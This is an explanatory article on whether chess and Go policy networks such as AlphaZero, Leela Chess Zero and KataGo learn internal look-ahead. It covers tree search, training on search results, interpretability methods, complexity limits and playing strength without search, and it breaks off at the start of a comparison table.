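# Learned look-ahead in chess and Go policy networks

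## What the networks are, and what look-ahead would mean

Many of the strongest chess and Go programs pair a neural network with a search through possible moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero made this design famous in 2017. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. Leela Zero, a separate program despite the similar name, and KataGo are open-source Go programs of the same family. In all of them, the network gives a quick judgement of a position, and the search tries out moves and replies.

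The network also plays well with the search switched off, when it goes from board to move in a single pass. Researchers disagree about what happens during that pass. The network may work out some of the moves to come, which is learned look-ahead, or it may match the position against a huge number of patterns learned in training. AI safety researchers took up the question because a network that had learned to search would be a small test case of learned optimisation (or mesa-optimisation), where training produces a system that runs its own optimisation process. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes learned optimisation as a possible source of new risks.

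Chess players can find a move by calculating or by recognizing a familiar pattern. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) uses the example of the Greek gift, an old sacrifice in which White's bishop captures the pawn on h7, the black king takes the bishop, and a white knight jumps to g5 with check. Someone who only looks at the starting position sees equal material and perhaps a little more space for White. Calculating Black's replies shows that White either mates or wins material, and so has a large advantage. But the sacrifice is common, and an experienced player may well play it on sight. The move is the same either way, which makes it hard to tell whether a network that plays it has looked ahead.

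### Policy, value and tree search

A neural network of this kind turns a position into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a large array of numbers and puts out another. The numbers in between are the activations, and one run from input to output is a forward pass. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the AlphaZero network as

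$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the learned parameters. The first output, $\mathbf{p}$, is the policy: a probability for each move. The second, $v$, is the value, an estimate of the result, on a scale where a loss counts −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. People speak of a policy network and a value network, but the two usually share nearly all their layers and split only at the end, into a policy head and a value head. Leela Chess Zero's value head gives separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, and the engine subtracts the third from the first when it needs a single number.

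The search is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It builds a tree of positions with the current one at the root. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the version in Leela Chess Zero. For every move from a position in the tree, the program stores the policy head's probability $p$, the number of visits so far $n$, and the average value $q$ of everything it has evaluated below that move. Each iteration starts at the root and keeps following the move with the highest score

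$$q + c \cdot p \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n_{\text{total}}}}{1+n}$$

where $n_{\text{total}}$ adds up the visits to all the moves from that position, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly as visits accumulate. The first term rewards moves that have turned out well. The second rewards moves that the policy rates highly, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

In an invented example, $c$ is 2 and the moves at the root have had 100 visits in total. One move has a policy probability of 0.60, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 2 × 0.60 × 10/81, or about 0.25. Another has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and the same average value, so its score is 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/5, or 0.30. The next visit goes to the second move, although the policy gives it one-twelfth the probability. If the positions below it prove good, its average value rises and it gets more visits, so the search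 can end up choosing a strong move that the policy underrates.

When an iteration reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once. The policy head supplies probabilities for the moves from there. The value travels back up the path and enters the averages, with its sign flipped at every step because what is good for one side is bad for the other. Checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule need no network, since the rules settle them exactly. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits. (In training, the same visit counts become the target that the policy head learns to predict.)

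AlphaZero ran 800 of these iterations for each move of its training games (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). In match play it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, examined 70 million, by Silver and colleagues' count. AlphaZero needed to examine fewer because its network steered the search towards promising positions.

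### The engine and the raw network

The engine is the network plus MCTS. The raw network runs one forward pass per position, with no tree search, and plays the move with the highest policy probability. An engine with a search budget of one position does the same.

When the raw network chooses a move, no part of the program tries moves on a board and inspects the results, so any look-ahead must happen in the activations. It must also fit into a fixed amount of computation, because a forward pass runs through each layer once, whatever the position. A step that depends on the outcome of an earlier step needs a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. MCTS has no such limit, because it can make more visits when given more time.

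The raw network also carries no activations over from one turn to the next, so it processes each position afresh. If it sacrifices a knight and then delivers mate after the opponent's reply, this doesn't prove that it had already computed the mate when it chose the sacrifice. By the second turn, the mate is one move away and much easier to find.

The phrase "without search" covers more than one way of playing. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent that plays the policy's top move from an agent that tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move with the best value. The policy agent needs one evaluation, while the value agent needs one for every legal move, for which they allow 20. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) places both among methods that almost eliminate search, together with fixed, shallow procedures that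 stand in for a tree. The value agent looks one move ahead using a loop outside the network, so the policy agent is the cleaner case for studying what happens inside the network. The name "Leela" is also ambiguous, since chess players usually mean the whole engine and Jenner and colleagues mean the network alone.

### Convolutional networks and the T82 transformer

Nearly all the work on this question concerns convolutional residual networks or transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. AlphaZero, Leela Zero and KataGo use convolutional residual networks. Leela Chess Zero used them too, and later moved to transformers.

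The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues examined takes as input a stack of 119 board-sized planes, which encode the current position and the seven before it. The input passes through 20 residual blocks, each of which outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each block applies two convolutions and adds the result to the block's input, which is why it is called "residual". A convolution computes the new numbers for a square from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The policy head then scores 73 types of move from each square.

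This design suits Go better than chess, as Silver and colleagues acknowledged. Go's rules are the same at every point of the board and depend on which points are adjacent, while a chess queen can cross the board in one move. With two convolutions to a block, information travels at most two squares per block. Opposite corners of a 19×19 Go board lie 18 diagonal steps apart, so a stone in one corner can affect the activations in the other only after about nine blocks. This matters for ladders, which are forced chases that can run across the entire board.

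*Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) gives 20 or 40 blocks with 256 planes as the standard size for Go programs, adopted from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo has the same overall design with many minor differences. One addition is that some layers average activations over the whole board and feed the average back in. This lets distant regions influence each other after fewer layers, though the average retains little about where something happened.

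The main network in the chess experiments is T82-768x15x24h, a Leela Chess Zero transformer. It treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a word or part of a word. Each square has a vector of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. Jenner and colleagues report that the network has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million.

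Squares exchange information through attention. Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360 in the network, and each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights. Each entry sets how much the vector on one square takes from the vector on another, so information can pass between any two squares, in either direction, within a single layer. An extra module, which Leela's developers call smolgen, adjusts these weights using a summary of the whole board. The input also gives T82 some chess geometry. It lists, for each square, which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move, and the encoding rotates the board so that the side to move is always in the same place.

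The policy head gives each move a raw score, called a logit, by combining one vector from the source square, where the piece stands, with one from the target square, where it lands. The logit for a knight move to g6, for example, depends only on the final vectors at the knight's square and at g6. The network then discards illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities. This way of scoring moves shaped much of the later research. Jenner and colleagues guessed from it that if T82 represents *future* moves at all, it might store them at their own source and target squares too, which gave them particular squares to examine.

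The original T82 also takes the seven preceding positions as input. This complicates experiments that add or remove a piece, because the altered position has no game history. Jenner and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a version that needs only the current board and matches the original in strength. Diogo Cruz's follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), also uses that version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original. T82 is no longer Leela's best network, and researchers have begun to analyze a stronger successor, BT4, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

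### A mate in three plies

One puzzle from Jenner and colleagues is a good running example. White is to move, and the black king is on h8, behind its pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only legal reply is to capture the knight with the h-pawn. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate.

Chess players call this a mate in two, because they count a turn by each side as one move. Research papers tend to count single turns, or plies, and by that count the line has three: knight to g6, pawn takes g6, rook to h4. In these papers, "3rd move" means the third ply, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The sequence is the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The first move's target square is g6 and the third's is h4. The network has to put a high probability on the knight move while the rook is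 still on d4 and the h-file is closed.

### Look-ahead, search and multi-move patterns

Researchers use three notions to explain how a single forward pass could arrive at the knight move. They do not all distinguish them in the same way, so the definitions here are working definitions.

Look-ahead means representing the future moves of a line internally and using them to choose the current move. Showing this in the puzzle would require evidence that the activations represent the rook's arrival on h4 before any piece has moved, and that disturbing this representation makes the knight sacrifice less likely. Without the second finding, the representation could be a by-product that the network doesn't use to choose its move.

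Search is look-ahead that also compares several lines. Jenner drew this distinction in a post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A network could follow one promising line, find that it fails, and fall back on a generally safe move without examining where that leads. This would be look-ahead but arguably not search. To show that a network searches, researchers would have to find at least two rival lines in its activations at once, and show that making one line turn out worse raises the probability of the other's first move.

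A multi-move pattern is a stored tactical configuration that includes where pieces will go in later moves and can be recognised without working those moves out. A commenter on Jenner's post illustrated this with the same puzzle. A network could learn in training that a knight move to g6 tends to be good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. It could later learn that the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A pattern with enough of these conditions would give the right answer nearly every time.

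Such a pattern also depends on h4, so erasing the network's information about that square would harm its answer whether it had followed the line or recognised the set-up. The commenter therefore wanted evidence about generalisation instead, and proposed a thought experiment in which a network is trained both to choose moves and to detect forced mates. One tactical theme is removed from the mate examples but left in the move examples. A network that looks ahead could still detect the mate by following the correct moves it has learned and evaluating the final position. A network that relies on patterns would miss it, because its training never included this theme with the label "mate".

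One of the paper's authors replied that the two notions lie on a continuum. A mechanism might work only for a king on h8, or also for its mirror image on a8, or for any piece that lands on g6, or for blocked checkmates of every kind. The author saw no obvious point on that scale where pattern recognition stops. The commenter thought breadth was irrelevant, because looking ahead means stepping through the positions and seeing what is there, which works even for combinations nobody has met before. On this stricter reading, a network can satisfy the definition of look-ahead given above and still only be recognising patterns.

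### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind predicts the fact, such as how mobile White's pieces are, from a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe does well on positions it was not trained on, the activations carry that information in an accessible form. Every fact about a position, including the best move, follows from the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute it even if the network had not. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and run controls. McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the network's raw input and on random targets, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of T82 with random parameters. Even a good probe shows only a correlation, which does not establish whether later layers use the information.

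Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The experimenter runs the network on a puzzle and on a corrupted copy with one small change, such as an extra pawn. In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's destination and the king. The experimenter then reruns the original puzzle, but replaces the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run before the remaining layers are computed. If the correct move's probability falls, the replaced activations held information that the later layers needed and that differs between the two boards. The effect is usually measured as the change in the correct move's log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. A fall of 1.5 takes a move from 50% to about 18%.

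Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter sets part of the network to zero and observes how the output changes. The part can be as small as one of the 4,096 entries in a head's attention table. Zeroing that entry stops one square from using information from one other square through that head. The part may never be zero in normal operation, so a drop in performance could come from general disruption. Comparing the result with the same ablation elsewhere in the network helps rule that out.

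The last tool, the logit lens, applies the network's output head to the activations of a middle layer. Its name comes from a 2020 blog post about language models by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. For a chess network, it gives the move probabilities that would result if the computation stopped early. T82 rescales its activations after every attention and feed-forward step, and its policy head was trained on vectors that had been through all of that rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore keep the rescaling, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, and pass the 64 vectors to the ordinary policy head. Unlike a probe, this method involves no extra training, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzle by itself. Its results are still partly hypothetical, because the policy head never receives a middle layer's activations in a normal run.

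## How the results of search are trained into the network

In AlphaZero-style training, a tree search improves the network's move probabilities, and training then adjusts the network to match the result more closely. The policy head therefore learns throughout training to imitate the output of look-ahead search, even though the raw network runs no tree search when it picks a move. Training on search results doesn't show whether the network itself looks ahead to reach the same moves.

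Two groups developed the method independently. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind used it to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which they introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The first version of their paper came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before it was published.

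### One round of training

AlphaGo Zero starts from random weights and plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 iterations of MCTS, guided by the current network. The search formula given in the previous section is called PUCT. It is based on Christopher Rosin's 2011 work on choosing between gambles with advice from a "predictor". In AlphaGo Zero, the policy head is the predictor, and its probabilities are called the prior.

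After the last iteration, the program turns the visit counts $N_a$ of the moves at the root into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{N_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N_b^{1/\tau}}$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of the most visited move approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero uses a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, so that the games vary, and a temperature near 0 after that. Leela Chess Zero trains its policy head on the unadjusted visit shares.

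The program stores each position with two labels, the search probabilities $\pi$ and the final result $z$, which is +1 or −1 for the player to move. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's outputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ to reduce the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \kappa \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error of the value head. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, which is smallest when the two agree. The third is a light penalty on large weights, with $\kappa = 0.0001$.

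A search that follows the prior could miss a good move indefinitely if the network gave it almost no probability. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the prior at the root, with a weight of one quarter. It also tests each new network in 400 games and uses it for self-play only if it wins more than 55% of them. It played 4.9 million games in its three-day training run.

The training data omit most of the search, including the positions and replies it examined and the values it calculated along the way. For the knight sacrifice on g6, the stored example would contain the position before the sacrifice, a high probability for the knight move and the eventual win, but not the rook's move to h4.

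### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the third is a winning sacrifice to which the network assigns a very low probability. The search runs 800 iterations. The numbers here are invented.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Target | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.05 | 680 | 0.85 | −0.80 |

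If the three moves look equally good at first, the search first tries C within about 20 iterations. At the counts in the table, PUCT gives the three moves equal scores when C's average value is about $0.24c$ above A's and $0.17c$ above B's. With $c = 2$, as in the earlier example, those gaps are 0.48 and 0.34 on the scale from −1 to +1.

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the network's probability minus the target, $p_a - \pi_a$. Gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction, so the logits of A and B fall and C's rises. If training could change the three logits directly, one full step would turn the probabilities into 0.55, 0.29 and 0.16. B's probability rises a little even though its logit falls, because A's logit falls further. But training can change the logits only by changing weights that the network also uses for every other position, so training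 on any position, including this sacrifice, affects the network's moves in the others.

In this example, the cross-entropy starts at 2.65 and can't fall below 0.52, its value when the network matches the target exactly. This minimum is above zero because the target spreads some probability over A and B.

A simpler target would give all the probability to the move that the search chose. Anthony and colleagues compared this target with visit shares in Hex. The networks mispredicted the search's chosen move about equally often, 47.0% of the time with the single-move target and 47.7% with visit shares. But the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games against the other. They attribute this to visit shares reflecting how much a mistake matters. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its visits between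 them, so training penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the wrong one.

### Why later rounds reach deeper

Expert Iteration calls the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The first expert in the Hex experiments was an ordinary MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move, which used no network and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. After training on this expert's choices, the apprentice played without searching and won 87 of 162 games against it. Anthony and colleagues then used the apprentice to guide the search, and the improved expert beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, apprentices playing alone comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds.

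The mate from the previous section shows how such rounds can carry a result back to earlier positions. Suppose the search looks only one ply ahead. In the first round, it reaches positions where the pawn has already captured on g6 and White's rook can go to h4. It tries the rook move, finds checkmate, and gives that move most of its visits. From these games, the policy head learns to play the rook move and the value head learns that White is winning.

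In the second round, the search runs from positions just after the knight's check. Black has one legal move, and the value head now rates the resulting position as won for White. White also wins these games, so the value head learns that Black is already lost before capturing the knight. In the third round, White's search tries the knight move, gets this evaluation, and visits the move heavily. The policy head then learns to play the move, even though the mate is three plies deep and no search has gone more than one ply ahead.

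A real search would find this mate in a single round, but the same process applies to longer lines. Ideally, if each search reaches $d$ plies beyond what the network has learned, $k$ rounds can carry a result back about $k \times d$ plies. This works only if the right positions turn up in training and the network generalises correctly between them. Mistakes can travel backwards in the same way.

In reinforcement learning terms, this is approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes Expert Iteration and AlphaZero as versions in which each improvement covers several steps instead of one. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo Zero's training "projects" the stronger search policy back into the network. The network learns the closest approximation that training can find, and may lose whatever it cannot represent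 or generalise.

The value head is trained to predict the result of the whole game, so in Go even the first round gives it information from hundreds of plies ahead. That information is noisy because both sides may have made mistakes between the position and the end of the game.

Experiments support the idea that search matters most as a source of training data. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* examined MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the rules. The experiments tested each use of planning separately in several environments, including 9×9 Go and the puzzle game Sokoban. Planning helped most during learning, by computing targets and generating data, and less when the trained system chose its moves.

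If a network finds a move that is good only because of what happens several plies later, that is not enough to show that the network looked that far ahead. The depth may have come from many rounds of training on search results.

According to Jenner and colleagues, the developers of T82, the main network in the chess experiments, trained it by supervised learning on MCTS results from an earlier model, so its own probabilities never guided the searches it learned from. Jenner and colleagues still consider the objective similar, because a network in the usual loop also learns to match the output of a search. Sandmann and colleagues note that a transformer Ruoss and colleagues trained in 2024 learned instead from evaluations by Stockfish, which also uses search.

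### What the visit counts approximate

PUCT began as a hand-made rule, and for some years there was no good account of why its visit counts should make a good training target. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied one. They showed that the visit shares approximate the solution $\mathbf{y}$ of

$$\max_{\mathbf{y}} \left[\sum_a q_a y_a - \lambda_N \, \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y})\right], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

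where $q_a$ is the search's average value for move $a$, $N$ is the total number of visits and $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The first term is the value a player would expect by choosing moves with probabilities $\mathbf{y}$. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to penalise departures from the network's prior. The target is thus a compromise between what the search found and what the network already believed. The weight on the prior, $\lambda_N$, falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

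In the invented example, $\lambda_N$ is about 0.07, and the exact solution's probabilities for A, B and C are almost the same as their visit shares. If the search ran four times as long and the values stayed the same, C's probability would rise from 0.85 to about 0.92.

This connects AlphaZero to training methods that use no tree search. Regularised policy optimisation raises the probability of moves with high estimated value while keeping the new policy close to the old one. On this account, MCTS performs the same kind of update, with a tree supplying the value estimates. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) combined regularised policy optimisation with a learned model and matched MuZero on Atari games without deep search. Atari games are very different from chess tactics, but the result makes it harder to argue that a strong policy must have learned from deep search.

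The approximation gets worse when the search is short compared with the number of moves. Grill and colleagues proved that, if the exact solution stays fixed during the search and each move is given one extra visit to simplify the proof, no move's visit share differs from that solution by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. This bound is 0.0025 for three moves and 800 visits, but 0.18 for the 362 moves on an empty Go board, including the pass, and 1,600 visits. A late discovery also takes many more visits to show up in the counts, and a move with no visits can't benefit from the search. When Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution throughout a scaled-down MuZero, it did much better at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with 5 simulations per move, mostly because of the better training target. With 50 simulations, the better target made no noticeable difference, and the gain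 was smaller and came mostly from using the exact solution inside the search.

### The Gumbel variant

A search with very few simulations can make the policy worse. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. The network's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true values are 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from these probabilities has an expected value of 0.2. If a search can try only two moves and picks the two most probable, it misses the good one and scores 0.

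Their remedy starts by adding a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each logit. Taking the moves with the highest totals is equivalent to sampling moves from the policy without repeats. The search evaluates the sampled moves and picks the one with the highest sum of random number, logit and transformed value. Using the same random numbers in both steps guarantees that the chosen move is on average at least as good as a move drawn from the policy, as long as the values are correct. In the example, the good move is among the two sampled 49% of the time. If the final choice gives the values enough weight, the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

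The training target also changes because, according to *MiniZero* (2023), visit counts can't serve as the target when the search samples so few moves. The Gumbel version adds a transformed value to each move's logit and converts the sums into probabilities. Moves that the search never visited get the network's estimate for the whole position, so they count as average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method's provable improvement unusual among variants of MCTS. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares Gumbel and PUCT agents that share the same networks, in chess and 9×9 Go.

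Danihelka and colleagues trained agents on 9×9 Go with as few as 2 simulations per move, and found that Gumbel MuZero clearly outperformed MuZero when there were few simulations. With two simulations, the search can only compare two moves by the positions that immediately follow them. Anything deeper that the network learns must come from repeated rounds of training or from game results.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

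Space is one limit on whether a single forward pass could reproduce the search itself and not only its results. With 362 moves available at each ply, a complete three-ply tree in Go has about 47 million lines. Each layer of AlphaGo Zero's network holds 256 numbers for each of the board's 361 points, or 92,416 in total, so the tree has roughly 500 times as many lines as a layer has numbers.

The gap between the size of the tree and the size of a layer is smaller in chess. If each position has 30 legal moves, a complete three-ply tree has 27,000 lines, and each layer of T82 holds 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers. That is less than two numbers per line, and the layer must also hold everything else the network needs. At five plies the tree has 24 million lines, and the ratio of lines to numbers is about as bad as in Go.

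These counts rule out a network that represents every line separately, but not one that looks ahead selectively, as people and MCTS do. An 800-iteration search visits far fewer positions than the full three-ply chess tree contains, and considering three moves at each of three plies gives only 27 lines. Checking a known mate takes less computation than finding one, since it requires only one first move for White, every reply for Black, and one answer to each. In the knight puzzle, Black has a single legal reply, so the proof is one line of three plies. The network can also reuse computation across lines, because the fact that a rook on h4 would give check may matter in many of them.

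The other limit is the number of layers, and complexity theory has a general result about it. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that transformers with modest numerical precision, growing with the logarithm of the input length, can compute only what is in the logspace-uniform version of a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, while the number of gates grows only polynomially. Each gate can check whether enough of its inputs are on. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision, well beyond anything practical.

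The paper's intuitive explanation for the limit is that transformers train quickly because they do so much work in parallel, which leaves them few sequential steps. The argument should extend to other massively parallel networks. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that such transformers cannot solve any problem proven to lie outside this class.

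Crâşmaru and Tromp (2001) proved in *Ladders Are PSPACE-Complete* that ladders, the forced chases of Go, are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the input, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Lichtenstein and Sipser showed in *GO is Polynomial-Space Hard* that Go as a whole is also at least this hard, by translating logical formulas into Go positions. A formula might ask whether there is some $x$ such that for every $y$ there is some $z$ that makes a condition true. Similarly, a player asks whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins. Wolfe adds in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that Go under Japanese rules is EXPTIME-complete, which is harder still.

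Together, these theorems imply that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and modest precision can judge every ladder correctly on boards of every size. A computer can solve every problem in logspace-uniform TC⁰ with memory that grows only logarithmically, but some problems in PSPACE are known to need more, and so does every PSPACE-complete problem under the usual definition of completeness.

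### Why the theorems do not settle one board

The proofs concern what happens as the board grows without limit, but real programs play on boards of fixed size, where the number of positions is finite. John Tromp and others have calculated the exact number of legal positions on a 19×19 board, which is about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ (Shotwell, 2016, *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*). In principle, a very shallow network could store the best move for each position in a table and need no look-ahead. The only obstacle is the table's impossible size, and the theorems don't specify how large or deep a network must be for a 19×19 board or for chess on 64 squares.

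Complexity proofs also concern the worst case. The hard ladders are constructed to give the players many real choices, while an ordinary ladder leaves each side with one sensible move at a time. A contributor to the Go forum thread *Combinatoric ladder* (2019) says that a simple program can easily settle most ladders by brute force, even when they cross the whole board. PSPACE-completeness therefore doesn't explain a network's trouble with ladders like these. More likely causes are practical, such as the length of the chase, how far information must travel through the layers, and what the network has learned in training.

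*Winning Ways*, a classic work on the mathematics of games, similarly complains that a hardness proof "says little about the difficulties of calculating good strategies" (quoted in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*).

### What the training objective leaves open

The objective pushes the network's answers towards those of a search but does not specify how the network should compute them. Suppose one network finds the knight sacrifice by following the line to h4 and another by recognising the arrangement of pieces. If they give the same probabilities and values in every training position, their policy and value losses are identical. Their total losses could then differ only through the penalty on large weights, which depends on the size of the weights and not on what they compute.

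Training could plausibly produce a network that looks ahead or one that relies on patterns. Few middlegame positions repeat exactly, so the network has to handle ones it has never seen, and a general method for stepping through moves could cover many tactics at once. But such a method uses up layers. Patterns may need fewer, and repeated training can teach the network the right move for a pattern without the network ever calculating the moves that justify it. How much each of these factors matters depends on the network's size, its training data and the biases of gradient descent, none of which the loss function specifies.

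In early descriptions of these systems, Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo Zero's raw network plays "without using any lookahead", and Anthony and colleagues compare networks of this kind to fast human intuition. Both descriptions are fair if they mean that no search program is running. But neither paper examined the network's activations, so these descriptions don't settle whether some form of look-ahead had developed inside the network.

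## How strong the networks are without search

AlphaGo Zero's developers did measure how well its raw network plays. They used the Elo scale, which turns rating differences into expected scores. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Only differences within one pool of players mean anything, so a Go rating can't be compared with a chess rating, or an online rating with a tournament rating.

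### Go: AlphaGo Zero, KataGo and ELF OpenGo

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero's raw network an Elo rating of 3,055. That is just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, a complete program with tree search, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol a year later, was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero with search was rated 5,185. By the Elo formula, the raw network should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan but win only about one game in 200,000 against AlphaGo Zero with search. Nobody has played enough games to check the second figure, which is inferred from a chain of results between more closely matched opponents.

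KataGo's raw network is also strong by human standards. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, put it at about the level of a top-100 European player. This estimate is rough, since elsewhere in the paper they call it competitive with top professionals, a higher standard. Against an opponent that used 1,600 visits per move, the raw network won 27 of 3,200 games, a deficit of about 830 Elo points.

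In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat the raw network in 99.9% of games by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Human amateurs beat this adversary. The network's rating therefore describes its results against ordinary opponents and does not rule out gross errors in positions that such opponents rarely create.

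More search keeps helping even when the engine already searches a lot. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) built an open version of AlphaZero for Go. They played its final model against itself, giving one side twice as much search, at budgets from 800 to 25,600 iterations per move. White won 80–90% of games when it had the extra search, and Black won 55–75% when it did. Black's benefit shrank almost to nothing at the largest budgets, perhaps because White starts with 7.5 bonus points for moving second.

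Two copies of one network explore similar moves, so the copy with more search may search every move its opponent searches. For this reason, Tian and colleagues also ran matches between two different models, and doubling the search still added about 200 Elo points.

ELF OpenGo's network played better with search, so its judgement was imperfect, because a network with perfect judgement would gain nothing from search. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. The gain doesn't rule out internal look-ahead, since a network that looked three plies ahead would also benefit from a deeper search.

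### DeepMind's chess transformer

The best-known measurement in chess comes from a network trained on Stockfish's evaluations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to run one after another.

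Each evaluation was converted into a win percentage, and the range from 0 to 100 was divided into 128 equal bins. The transformer receives a position and a move, both written as text, and predicts the bin. To play, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected win percentage. The network never receives the position after the move, so it has to compute the move's effect internally.

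The largest model has 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895, but its rating against bots on the site was only 2299.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this gap of almost 600 points. People resign lost positions where bots would play on, ratings may not be comparable between the two pools of players, and bots may punish the model's occasional tactical errors more severely.

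The program also used a little search. The model sometimes played indecisively in won positions, because a mate in three and a mate in five both count as a 100% chance of winning. When its five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Leela's ratings also vary. A bot that plays only the policy's top move is rated above 2600 on Lichess, while Ruoss and colleagues measured 2224 for T82's policy over just 37 games, mostly against other bots.

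### The policy's top move and the best value

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament in which AlphaZero and T82 each played in three ways: with the policy's top move, with the move that had the best value after trying every legal move, and with 400 iterations of MCTS. (They describe T82 as convolutional, but it is a transformer.) *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) and a later paper by Monroe and colleagues compared the first two ways for newer networks. All three papers fix the 270-million-parameter model's rating at 2299, so their ratings are roughly comparable.

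| Network | Measured by | Elo, top policy move | Elo, best value | Puzzles, top policy move | Puzzles, best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
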